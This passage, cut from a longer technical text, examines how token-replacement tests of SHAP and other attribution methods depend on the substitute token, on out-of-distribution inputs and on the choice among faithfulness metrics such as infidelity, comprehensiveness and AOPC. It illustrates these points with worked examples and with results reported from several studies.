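Replacing a token with a zero embedding avoids adding another word, but the network has never processed a zero embedding before. A random token is a real word, but it can produce an unnatural sentence such as "The soup was very Tuesday", and "Tuesday" may itself affect the prediction. Averaging over many random tokens reduces the influence of any one word but does not make the sentences more natural.

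A language model can propose words that fit, and the test can average the classifier's output over them, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the language model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "good", 0.3 to "hot" and 0.2 to "bad", and the classifier's outputs for the three versions are 0.92, 0.60 and 0.10. The average is 0.66, so Δ is 0.26, compared with 0.38 when the word is absent. The change is smaller partly because half of the weight goes to the original word. This version of the test measures how much "good" adds beyond what the rest of the sentence suggests.

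Replacing a token with text from other examples keeps the style of the dataset. In a test on restaurant reviews, the substitute for "good" might be "slow" or "friendly". Both are natural in a review, but they can also affect the model's output, so a single substitute gives a poor estimate of the output without "good".

#### Words split into pieces

Attributions are assigned to tokens, and a token may be only part of a word. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied SHAP to a model that detects dementia from transcripts of speech. Among tokens that occurred at least ten times, "ing" had the second-highest average attribution towards dementia. Replacing only "ing" leaves the rest of the word in place, so the test would show the effect of damaging the word rather than removing it.

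If a tokenizer splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", deleting "un" leaves a common word with the opposite meaning, while replacing it with [UNK] leaves "helpful" beside an unknown fragment. By default, SHAP's text masker returns the masked text as a string, which the model's tokenizer then has to split again, and it may split the remaining letters differently.

Testing whole words avoids most of this. One adds up the attributions of a word's pieces, replaces all the pieces together and compares the sum with the output change. The sum works well with the fixed_context=1 setting if SHAP's tree groups the pieces together. For a word with pieces a and b,

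φₐ + φ_b = Δₐ + Δ_b − I − (shares of larger groups' interactions)

where I is the interaction between the pieces. Because I = Δₐ + Δ_b − Δₐ_b, the first three terms equal Δₐ_b, the effect of masking both pieces. The interaction inside the word no longer causes any replacement error, and only the word's interactions with the rest of the text remain.

### SHAP's default mask

Maeda and Lu do not state which mask SHAP used to calculate the attributions. Unless they changed the default, it was probably [MASK], whereas they tested the attributions with [UNK]. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker uses the tokenizer's own mask token, or "…" if the tokenizer has none. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* explains that passing a tokenizer is enough to set up a text masker. A configuration file for a DeBERTa-v3-large tokenizer on Hugging Face lists [MASK] and [UNK] as separate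 tokens.

The default replacement differs for some models. For generative language models, one copy of SHAP's code uses "..." and merges each run of masked tokens into a single "...". This shortens a long masked passage to almost nothing, which combines the effects of masking and deletion.

SHAP's text masker also produces only one masked version of a text for each set of absent tokens, rather than averaging over possible words. An attribution of 0.1 for "narrator" therefore measures what "narrator" adds compared with the mask token, which may differ from what it adds compared with "author" or "character". For an exam question of average length, the base value φ₀ would be the predicted DIF of 124 [MASK] tokens in a row.

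### When the attribution and the test use different references

An attribution calculated with one substitute and tested with another answers a different question from the one that the test asks. With fixed_context=1, the difference is easy to write down. Let f be the model's output, and let c be the sum of the interaction shares that SHAP subtracts from the token's effect. If SHAP uses [MASK] and the test uses [UNK], then

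φ = f(original) − f(with [MASK]) − c

Δ = f(original) − f(with [UNK])

Δ − φ = f(with [MASK]) − f(with [UNK]) + c

The original prediction cancels out, so apart from c, the replacement error is the difference between the model's outputs for two artificial texts. This difference would remain even if the attribution described the effect of [MASK] perfectly.

In the soup review, the attribution of "good" is 0.34, and masking the word lowers the output from 0.92 to 0.54. If [UNK] lowers it further, to 0.47, then Δ is 0.45 and the replacement error is 0.11. The difference between the two substitutes accounts for 0.07 of this error, and interactions account for the other 0.04. Someone who saw only the total might take all of it as error in the attribution.

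Rerunning the test with the substitute that SHAP used would separate the two parts of the error. The error that remains is c, and the rest comes from the mismatch between substitutes. For the 2025 study, this would take one extra model run per replaced token, or about 8,400 runs for the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens in 4,200 questions. A fixed difference between [MASK] and [UNK] would leave the correlation unchanged, but a difference that varies from question to question could lower it.

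Other attribution methods have the same problem. Crothers and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a zero embedding and then replaced tokens with [UNK]. LIME usually deletes words, so a test with [UNK] measures how well its coefficients predict the effect of a different change. A mismatched test can still be useful, since a good result shows that the attributions predict more than one kind of change. But a bad result does not show that the attributions are inaccurate for the baseline or deletion used to compute them.

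### Out-of-distribution inputs

Using the same substitute twice removes the mismatch, but the model may still respond oddly to that substitute. An input unlike a model's training data is out of distribution, and training does not determine how the model should respond to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gave an early detailed account of why this matters for explanations.

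Hase and colleagues object to masking because, on unfamiliar inputs, the size of the change in output depends partly on the model's random initial weights and its developers' design choices. The attribution then reflects these as well, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Another objection, which is common, is that masking makes it unclear whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues argue that the cause is clear for one trained model, because someone replaced the features and the prediction changed.

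If a model learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, masking the only word in an input always leaves [MASK], which the model never saw in training. Each word's measured effect is therefore its own score minus the model's arbitrary score for [MASK]. If one training run gives [MASK] a score of 0.5 and another gives it 0.3, every word seems to contribute 0.2 more in the second run, even if both models learned the same scores for the words.

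Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers: deletion, [MASK], zero embeddings, averaging over words proposed by a language model, and an attention mask, which stops the rest of the network from using the token. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in film reviews and in pairs of sentences, and measured how far accuracy fell. [MASK] and the attention mask reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with [MASK]. With RoBERTa, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with the attention mask. Averaging over proposed words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

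Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the inputs are, which suits some of these methods better than others. If a language model replaces "good" with "bad", the review still reads naturally, but its sentiment has changed, so the classifier can be marked wrong for a correct prediction. The poor result for proposed words may therefore come from the new words changing the evidence, not from unfamiliar inputs. The comparison also leaves out [UNK], so it does not show whether [UNK] would have done as well as [MASK].

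The replacement test changes far less of the text. Crothers and colleagues compared the internal representations of texts before and after masking. Two [UNK] tokens moved the representations of film reviews averaging 12 tokens far from those of normal reviews, but masking a couple of tokens had a relatively minor effect on Wikipedia comments averaging 97 tokens. Maeda and Lu's questions are longer still on average, so a single [UNK] probably leaves most of them close to normal text, though it could have a larger effect on a question of one or two sentences.

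With exact Shapley values, unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for φ than for Δ. The test masks one token, but a Shapley value averages over partial texts that are missing about half their tokens on average. A large replacement error could therefore come from the attribution's dependence on the model's outputs for heavily masked text. The fixed_context=1 setting reduces this risk because heavily masked texts affect the attribution only through the corrections.

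Keeping the text natural does not guarantee a small or sensible change in the output either. Crothers and colleagues give the example of a headline about a "recall vote" in Venezuela, which a classifier correctly labels as world news. That label depends on the particular word "vote". Replacing it with [UNK] changes the label to business news, and so does replacing it with "election", which is fluent and means nearly the same thing.

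### A fine-tuned model and an off-the-shelf model

Whether a substitute is out of distribution depends on the model as well as the text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small generative language model. They fine-tuned one for classification and used the other, a general instruction-following version, unchanged.

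One study replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, using several substitutes. For one of these, it trained another language model to fill the gaps fluently so that the text would fit a different label. The study counted an altered text as out of distribution if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the ranges across three attribution methods for film reviews.

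| Substitute | Fine-tuned model | Off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Erasure | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Fluent edits | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked the attribution methods by how few tokens they had to replace before the predicted label changed. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar whichever substitute they used. For the off-the-shelf model, the three language models that made fluent edits produced similar rankings, but the other substitutes did not. The choice of special token could therefore change which attribution method ranked best for that model.

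The results for the fine-tuned model are somewhat reassuring for the 2025 study, which also used fine-tuned models. But the low percentages may make the altered texts look more normal than they were. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style, so their measure may have missed strange text. Similar rankings also do not imply that the outputs changed by similar amounts.

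Fluent edits are a poor replacement for [UNK] in this test, although they look more natural. The editing model is meant to change the label, so it adds evidence for another class. Changing "good" to "awful", for example, would lower the output by much more than "good" contributed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh intended this, because they wanted to know how easily an edit could change the label.

### Seven language models and two substitutes

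*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) reported a larger comparison of substitutes. It used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The English data consisted of short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs for which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other (e-SNLI), and news articles (AG News). The comparison also included sentiment tests in six other languages.

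Their method scores sets of tokens that stay in the text, not single replacements. For each of 500 texts per dataset, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced it with text from other examples. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

In the example, the model's score for its prediction, s, is 0.78 for the full review, 0.50 for an empty text, and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The calculation was repeated with 50 random token sets of the same size. If the explanation's tokens have higher retention than 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

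The explanations came from gradients and from attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. These are some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Text from other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
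| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention explanation's win rate was far better than chance when the substitute was deletion, but 44 points lower, and worse than chance, when it was text from other examples. The gradient explanation's win rate was about 83% with either substitute, so it was slightly worse than attention with deletion and about 41 points better with text from other examples.

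That gap is an outlier. On the shorter-text datasets, deletion gave attention a higher win rate than text from other examples did in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, with a median advantage of 1.7 points. The median absolute gap was 2.4 points. On long reviews, text from other examples gave attention the higher win rate for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for two of them. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input severely, whereas borrowed text preserves its length.

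With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, English dataset and explanation method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, but the label is too strong for many of them, because nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that the paper reports for a few other results extend roughly two to six points either way. Only two were below 40%. Some failures were still clear, such as a review for which the gradient explanation of Llama 3.1 selected "a" over "gorgeous" and lost to every random set.

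Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the substitutes as strong evidence. They support this with cases where they think the correct verdict is known, including four in which the gradient explanation chose a word such as "a" and both substitutes gave a win rate of 0%. But they judged these explanations wrong partly because the words seemed unimportant to a human reader, and they also find almost no correlation between win rates and agreement with human explanations. Agreement between the substitutes is still better than disagreement, but both can have the same fault, especially when both remove 80% of the original text.

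For the same reason, a 44-point gap does not imply that [UNK] and deletion would differ as much in a test that changes one token. A small check in the paper tests [UNK] more directly. On 100 short reviews with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with [UNK], while gradients had 52.8% and 22.0%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking gives degenerate results for generative models and did not use it in their main tests. These models often have no mask token and little or no training on an unknown-word token, so a procedure designed for DeBERTa may not suit them.

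### Training the model on masked text

One remedy is to make the substitute familiar to the model during training. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with a random 50% to 95% of the tokens removed and the label unchanged. After this training, accuracy on texts with missing tokens improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between substitutes almost disappeared. Later research uses the term "faithfulness-measurable" for models prepared for such tests by masked training.

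Masked training can also make the output for a masked question easier to interpret. Without it, the output may be an arbitrary result of inserting a special token. If a model learns to predict DIF from questions with random words hidden, the prediction that minimises its squared error is the average DIF of questions with the same visible words. Its output for a masked question then estimates the DIF one should expect without knowing the hidden word.

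The new models were only 0.7 points less accurate on average across six datasets, but each training batch was twice as large. Explanations also scored worse on the new models. In one dataset, removing the most important tokens found by a random search lowered a standard model's confidence by 56 points and the new model's by 32. Hase and colleagues take such differences as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the standard models' scores. The new model may also rely on a wider range of words, since it has learned to make predictions with many of them missing.

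For a replacement test, it would make more sense to hide only a few tokens in many of the training examples, because the test hides only one. The test would also have to use the same substitute as the training, because training with [MASK] does not necessarily prepare a model to handle [UNK].

This remedy helps only if people use the newly trained model, because the results don't describe the one it replaced. F-Fidelity, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, has a related limitation. Basu and Chakraborty say it fine-tunes a model on altered inputs and evaluates explanations on the adapted model. An explanation may fit that model better or worse than it fits the original. The method also requires access to the model's weights and new training for each dataset, so it cannot test a model available only through a company's interface.

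### Testing several substitutes side by side

If retraining is impractical, one can repeat the test with several substitutes. For 4,200 questions, replacing the tokens with the highest and lowest attributions, one at a time, with each of four substitutes takes 33,600 model runs. Calculating the SHAP attributions takes about a million runs, at roughly 250 per question, so the replacement tests add about 3% to the total.

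The most informative design varies the reference used to calculate the attributions as well as the substitute. Suppose one calculates φ once with [MASK] as the reference and once with [UNK], then tests each set of attributions with both substitutes. If each set predicts the output changes well only with its own substitute, the attributions are accurate but specific to that substitute. If the [UNK] attributions predict poorly even when [UNK] is the substitute, a mismatch between reference and substitute cannot be the reason. This design doubles the computation needed for the attributions, so it may have to be limited to a sample of the questions.

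A table with a separate correlation, bias and RMSE for each substitute is more useful than averaging the output changes across substitutes, which would hide the disagreement the comparison is meant to find. If replacing a token with [UNK] lowers the predicted DIF by 0.12 and deleting it lowers the predicted DIF by 0.04, no single attribution can match both, and a question writer who plans to use another word has no reason to prefer either figure.

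### Measuring the substitute's own effect

Part of Δ may come from inserting the substitute rather than from removing the original token. One can measure this part for a given substitute by replacing random tokens with it and looking for a shift common to those replacements.

A substitute can cause a common shift even if SHAP and the test both use it. Suppose the presence of [MASK] lowers the output by s, but further [MASK] tokens make no difference. In the test, replacing any token adds s to Δ. SHAP, however, divides s among all M tokens, because masking the whole text lowers the output by s only once. Each exact Shapley value therefore includes only s/M, and the replacement error is

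s − s/M = s × (1 − 1/M)

The same result holds with fixed_context=1 if the tree splits the text in half each time. With s = 0.046 and 124 tokens, the error is 0.0456, although each attribution rises by less than 0.0004. The error is about the size of the possible common shift in the continuous model's results, so that shift need not come from a mismatch between [MASK] and [UNK].

Replacing the same random tokens once with [MASK] and once with [UNK] would help distinguish these explanations. If the output falls by about 0.046 with both, the model is probably reacting to any special token. If it falls only with [UNK], and SHAP used [MASK], the mismatch is the more likely cause. If it falls with neither, the biases probably come from the attributions of the extreme tokens.

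Subtracting the average Δ of random tokens from every other Δ would correct for the effect of [UNK] itself if that effect were constant, but it may not be. Many random tokens are commas or small words such as articles, whereas the highest attribution often belongs to a noun or verb, and [UNK] may disturb a sentence more when it replaces a noun. Random tokens that match the tested ones in word type and position make a fairer comparison. Inserting [UNK] next to a token without removing anything shows the effect of [UNK] alone, although it makes the text one token longer.

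## How the test compares with other tests that change the input

Researchers test attributions in many other ways that involve changing a text and running the model again. All of these tests need something to put in a token's place, so the choice of substitute matters for them too. They differ in which tokens they change and in what they count as a good result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight such tests in a common form and sort them into three groups:

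- Correspondence tests check whether attributions predict or track changes in the output.
- Dependence tests check whether the output changes when the tokens that the explanation ranks as important are removed or altered.
- Tests of retained support and invariance check whether the important tokens are enough to preserve the output, or whether it stays the same when the other tokens change.

Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss token replacement, but by their definitions it is a correspondence test, because it compares attributions with output changes. It does not quite fit their common form, which scores the explanation of a single output. Token replacement yields only one attribution, φ, and one output change, Δ, per text, so the correlation can only be computed across texts.

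### Tests of whether attributions match output changes

For a set S of tokens, let Δ(S) be the output change when all the tokens in S are replaced or removed together, and let φ(S) be the sum of their attributions.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes:

infidelity = E_I [ ( φᵀI − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

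Here I is a random change subtracted from the input x, and φᵀI is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature. When tokens are either present or absent, infidelity becomes the average of [φ(S) − Δ(S)]². To calculate it, one draws sets of tokens from a chosen distribution, changes each set in turn, and averages the squared errors. Lower values are better. If the set were always the single token with the highest attribution, the average infidelity across texts would equal the square of the RMSE in the token replacement test.

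Faithfulness correlation uses random sets of a fixed size n:

faithfulness correlation = Corr_S ( Δ(S), φ(S) )

To run the test, one replaces many sets of tokens in the same text and correlates the change in output for each set with the sum of its attributions. Ancona and colleagues measured Sensitivity-n in much the same way.

The linear datamodeling score replaces the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, apply it to the tokens or sentences that lead a language model to generate a particular response:

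LDS = rank correlation over random sets K of ( f(only K), φ(K) )

One score comes from removing random parts of the input, recording the probability of the original response each time, and checking whether that probability tends to be higher when the remaining parts have a higher total attribution. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so log-probabilities would give the same score. Shanklin and colleagues do not cover this score either, but it also belongs with the correspondence tests.

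### Tests of whether important tokens matter or suffice

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency start from a set R of important tokens, usually the k tokens with the highest attributions:

comprehensiveness = f(all) − f(all but R)

sufficiency = f(all) − f(only R)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the important tokens are deleted, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when all the other tokens are deleted, and a smaller fall is better. The retention score in *ICE* is a rescaled form of sufficiency.

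The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids having to choose k. One removes the highest-ranked token, then the two highest, and so on until all N tokens are gone, and averages the falls in output:

AOPC = (1/N) Σₖ [ f(all) − f(all but the top k) ]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. The paper calls it "comprehensiveness", and calls the same average "sufficiency" when the lowest-ranked tokens go first, so scores with these names are not always comparable between papers.

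| Test | Tokens changed | Does the sign of φ count? | Does the size of φ count? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | the one with the highest or lowest φ | in bias and RMSE | yes in bias and RMSE, only relative size in r | across texts |
| Infidelity | random sets from a chosen distribution | yes | yes | within a text |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n tokens | yes | only relative size | within a text |
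| Linear datamodeling score | random sets | yes | only through the order of the sums | within a text |
| Comprehensiveness | the k highest, together | only through the ranking | no | within a text |
| Sufficiency | all except the k highest | only through the ranking | no | within a text |
| AOPC | the highest, then the two highest, and so on | only through the ranking | no | within a text |

Researchers usually average the within-text scores over many texts. This gives every text equal weight, whereas a few texts with very large attributions can dominate the correlation in the token replacement test.

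Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC also require an output whose fall counts in the explanation's favour, such as the probability of the predicted class. Maeda and Lu's continuous model has no such output, because a question writer may want to know about words that raise or lower the predicted DIF. Correspondence tests suit this model better because they compare the predicted change with the actual change in either direction.

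### Doubling every attribution

The soup review shows which tests depend on the size of the attributions. The attributions are 0.34 for "good", 0.06 for "very", 0.02 for "soup" and 0 for "The" and "was". The effects of removing each word alone are, in the same order, 0.38, 0.10, 0.02, 0 and 0. The table compares these attributions with a second set with every value doubled.

| Measure | Original attributions | Doubled attributions |
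|---|---|---|
| Bias over the five tokens | 0.016 | −0.068 |
| RMSE over the five tokens | 0.025 | 0.135 |
| Infidelity, one token at a time | 0.0006 | 0.0182 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one token at a time | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Linear datamodeling score, all 32 possible sets | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency, top two tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AOPC | 0.408 | 0.408 |

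Doubling the attributions makes the forecast for "good" badly wrong, since it predicts a drop of 0.68 when removing the word lowers the output by only 0.38. Only the bias, RMSE and infidelity reveal this. With SHAP values, a user could also notice the problem without any test, because the base value and the doubled attributions add up to 1.34, which is impossible for a probability. This check doesn't work for LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the output.

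Because ranking tests ignore the size of attributions, they can be used on methods whose scores are not in the units of the model's output, such as attention weights. A bias or RMSE calculated from attention weights would be meaningless, but a ranking test can still show whether the tokens with the most attention affect the output.

Doubling every attribution in every text also leaves the correlation in the token replacement test unchanged, but doubling them in only some texts changes it. Suppose the highest attributions in four texts are correctly 0.04, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.08. If a fault doubles every attribution in the first two texts, the correlation across texts falls from 1 to 0.69. Faithfulness correlation, the linear datamodeling score and the ranking tests would not detect the fault, because doubling every attribution in a text does not change any comparison within that text. Someone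 who uses attributions to decide which exam questions to revise first needs values that are comparable between questions, which a test that compares across texts can check.

"Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency do depend on the size of the attributions, because they scale the attributions to lie between 0 and 1 and use each one as the probability of keeping or removing a word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with larger average attributions then keeps more words. In a text of 100 words, about 20 remain if the average attribution is 0.2 and about 40 if it is 0.4, so a method can get a better sufficiency score just by producing larger numbers.

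Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores in a text to a power that makes their average the same for every method. This does not fully cancel the effect of doubling the scores. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 average 0.25. If they double to 0.2 and 0.8, raising them to the power that restores this average gives about 0.006 and 0.494, so doubling still changes the chance of keeping each word.

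### When tests disagree about the same explanation

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank sets of attributions in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three sets of attributions, with the two highest-ranked features in each counted as important.

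| Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the single-feature effects, so they would also pass the token replacement test perfectly. Yet they do worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because features 3 and 4 interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because either one can largely make up for the loss of the other. Since the attributions reflect only single-feature effects, they rank these two features last, even though they are the most important pair.

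The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in trained language models. The model in the example is not especially strange, however, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they check different claims, and that the right one depends on how people will use the explanation. They discuss the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5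 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors.

A replacement test of the highest attribution would reveal no error here, because missed payments have an attribution and an effect of 3. A different notice would score better on comprehensiveness, because removing missed payments and the short credit history lowers the log-odds by 7, while removing the original notice's two factors lowers them by 5.5. The original notice would score better on sufficiency, because keeping only its two factors loses 4 of the 9.5 points, while keeping only the other pair loses 6.5. An applicant looking for something to correct would probably care more about the effects of removal.

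#### Scores that depend on the model

AOPC can also give misleading comparisons between models, even when every attribution is correct. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four features, all present. The coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, and both models output 1. The coefficients are perfectly faithful attributions for both, but AOPC is 0.75 for the first model, which spreads its weight over more features, and 0.90 for the second, which relies mainly on one. The replacement error would be zero for both.

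Interactions between features also limit the possible scores. Edin and colleagues searched every order of removal for two further models, which combine the same pairs of features in different ways. The highest possible AOPC was 0.6 for the model in which either feature was enough to produce a pair's contribution. It was 0.925 for the model that required both, because removing either feature eliminated the pair's whole contribution.

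The limits vary widely in trained models too. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and about 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, the search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. When it kept five orders, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text on one A100 graphics processor.

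Normalization often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalized comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Across five datasets and both versions of AOPC, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in nine of ten comparisons. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared unnormalized scores across models.

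The correlation in the token replacement test has a similar weakness, because it depends on how widely the attributions vary in each model. This may partly explain why Maeda and Lu's categorical model has higher correlations.

#### Testing the tests

Disagreement alone does not show which test is wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed judging a test by its diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known, so the study paired real attributions with random ones. A test could do well on these pairs and still fail to distinguish between two plausible explanations.

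Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made harder pairs for explanations written in ordinary language. They edited a language model so that one version gave Berlin as the capital of France and another gave London. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the Berlin version, a good test should score the explanation that mentions Berlin above the one that mentions London.

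The results depended heavily on the model. One test, Filler Tokens, replaces the written reasoning with ellipses and measures how much the prediction changes. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, this test ranked the faithful explanation higher in 82% of fact-checking pairs with Qwen 2.5 but only 28% with Gemma 2. Failed edits are unlikely to explain the gap, because a separate check showed that the edits for this task had worked well in both models. In the final version, Zaman and Srivastava report that performance varied across tasks and models and that Filler Tokens performed best overall.

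Tests with a yes-or-no result did especially badly, and some had a diagnosticity close to zero. This is probably largely because ties count as failures, and a test with only two possible results often gives both explanations the same one. Versions that measured the size of the change did better, which is a reason to record Δ, as token replacement does, and not just whether the predicted label changes. But these were tests of written explanations, so their success rates do not carry over to tests of token attributions.

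### Agreement on importance without agreement on direction

An attribution can be right about how much a feature matters and wrong about which way it pushes the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured the two separately. Their study tested features inside a language model instead of tokens:

1. They ran GPT-2 Small on sentences from film reviews and took the internal activations of its seventh layer at the last token.
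2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, converted these activations into 32,768 features.
3. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of a sentence from the features. It was right 76% of the time.
4. They calculated SHAP values for the probe's output and averaged each feature's values over 2,000 sentences.
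5. They increased one feature at a time at the last token, let GPT-2 finish its calculation, and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

They did this for 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The rank correlation between the absolute SHAP values and the absolute effects was 0.256 and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With the signs included, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The SHAP values were therefore somewhat informative about which features had large effects, but not about whether increasing a feature made GPT-2 favour "wonderful" or "awful".

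The result for importance is modest and somewhat fragile. Ten random draws of 20 features each gave a similar average correlation (0.264), but no individual result remained significant after correction across all the draws. The SHAP values explained the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2's output, so the two could differ because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

The lack of agreement on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. For a linear probe, SHAP compares each feature with its average in a background sample, so the value averaged over many sentences is

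average φ = weight × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in the background sample)

Both samples came from random parts of the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero, and its sign is largely random. The probe's weights do not have this problem, and their signed correlation with the effects was 0.410. The direction of the effects was therefore partly predictable, but averaging the SHAP values had obscured it.

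SHAP values for individual sentences predicted effects better than averaged SHAP values, but still only weakly. In a separate experiment on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero instead of increasing them. Among the features active in each sentence, the mean signed correlation with the effects was 0.144 for that sentence's own SHAP values and −0.311 for the averaged ones. The token replacement test avoids the averaging problem because it compares each attribution with a change to the same text.

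The study still shows how a test that ignores the direction of a change can hide a failure. One of the dependence tests that Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct, the prediction gap on important features, measures only the absolute change in output. If a feature's attribution pointed towards "wonderful" but increasing the feature shifted GPT-2's output towards "awful", such a test would count the change as support for the explanation.

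Token replacement keeps the signs, but its correlation can hide the same failure. The test treats the tokens with the highest and lowest attributions separately, so the attributions in each group normally share a sign. Suppose the highest attributions in three texts are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and replacing the tokens changes the output by −0.05, −0.03 and −0.01. The correlation is 1, although every replacement moves the output in the wrong direction. The bias of −0.07 shows that something is wrong, but only the average output change of −0.03 or the sign agreement of zero shows that the direction is wrong.

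## What a pass or a failure shows about faithfulness

Someone who sees "narrator" highlighted in an exam question could take the highlighting as support for any of three claims:

1. Replacing "narrator" with [UNK] would change the model's prediction by about the size of the attribution.
2. The model's prediction is close to the DIF that appears when students answer the question.
3. The word "narrator" causes some of that DIF, so changing the word would make the question fairer.

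The token replacement test involves no students, so it bears only on the first claim.

### The prediction, the exam result and the cause

The second claim depends on how well the model predicts DIF. The four gender models that Maeda and Lu trained explained only about a third of the variance in DIF (R² of .31 to .33). Since DIF has a standard deviation of 0.52, a typical prediction error is about √(1 − 0.33) × 0.52 = 0.43, which is large given that a DIF of 1 may be a reason to review a question.

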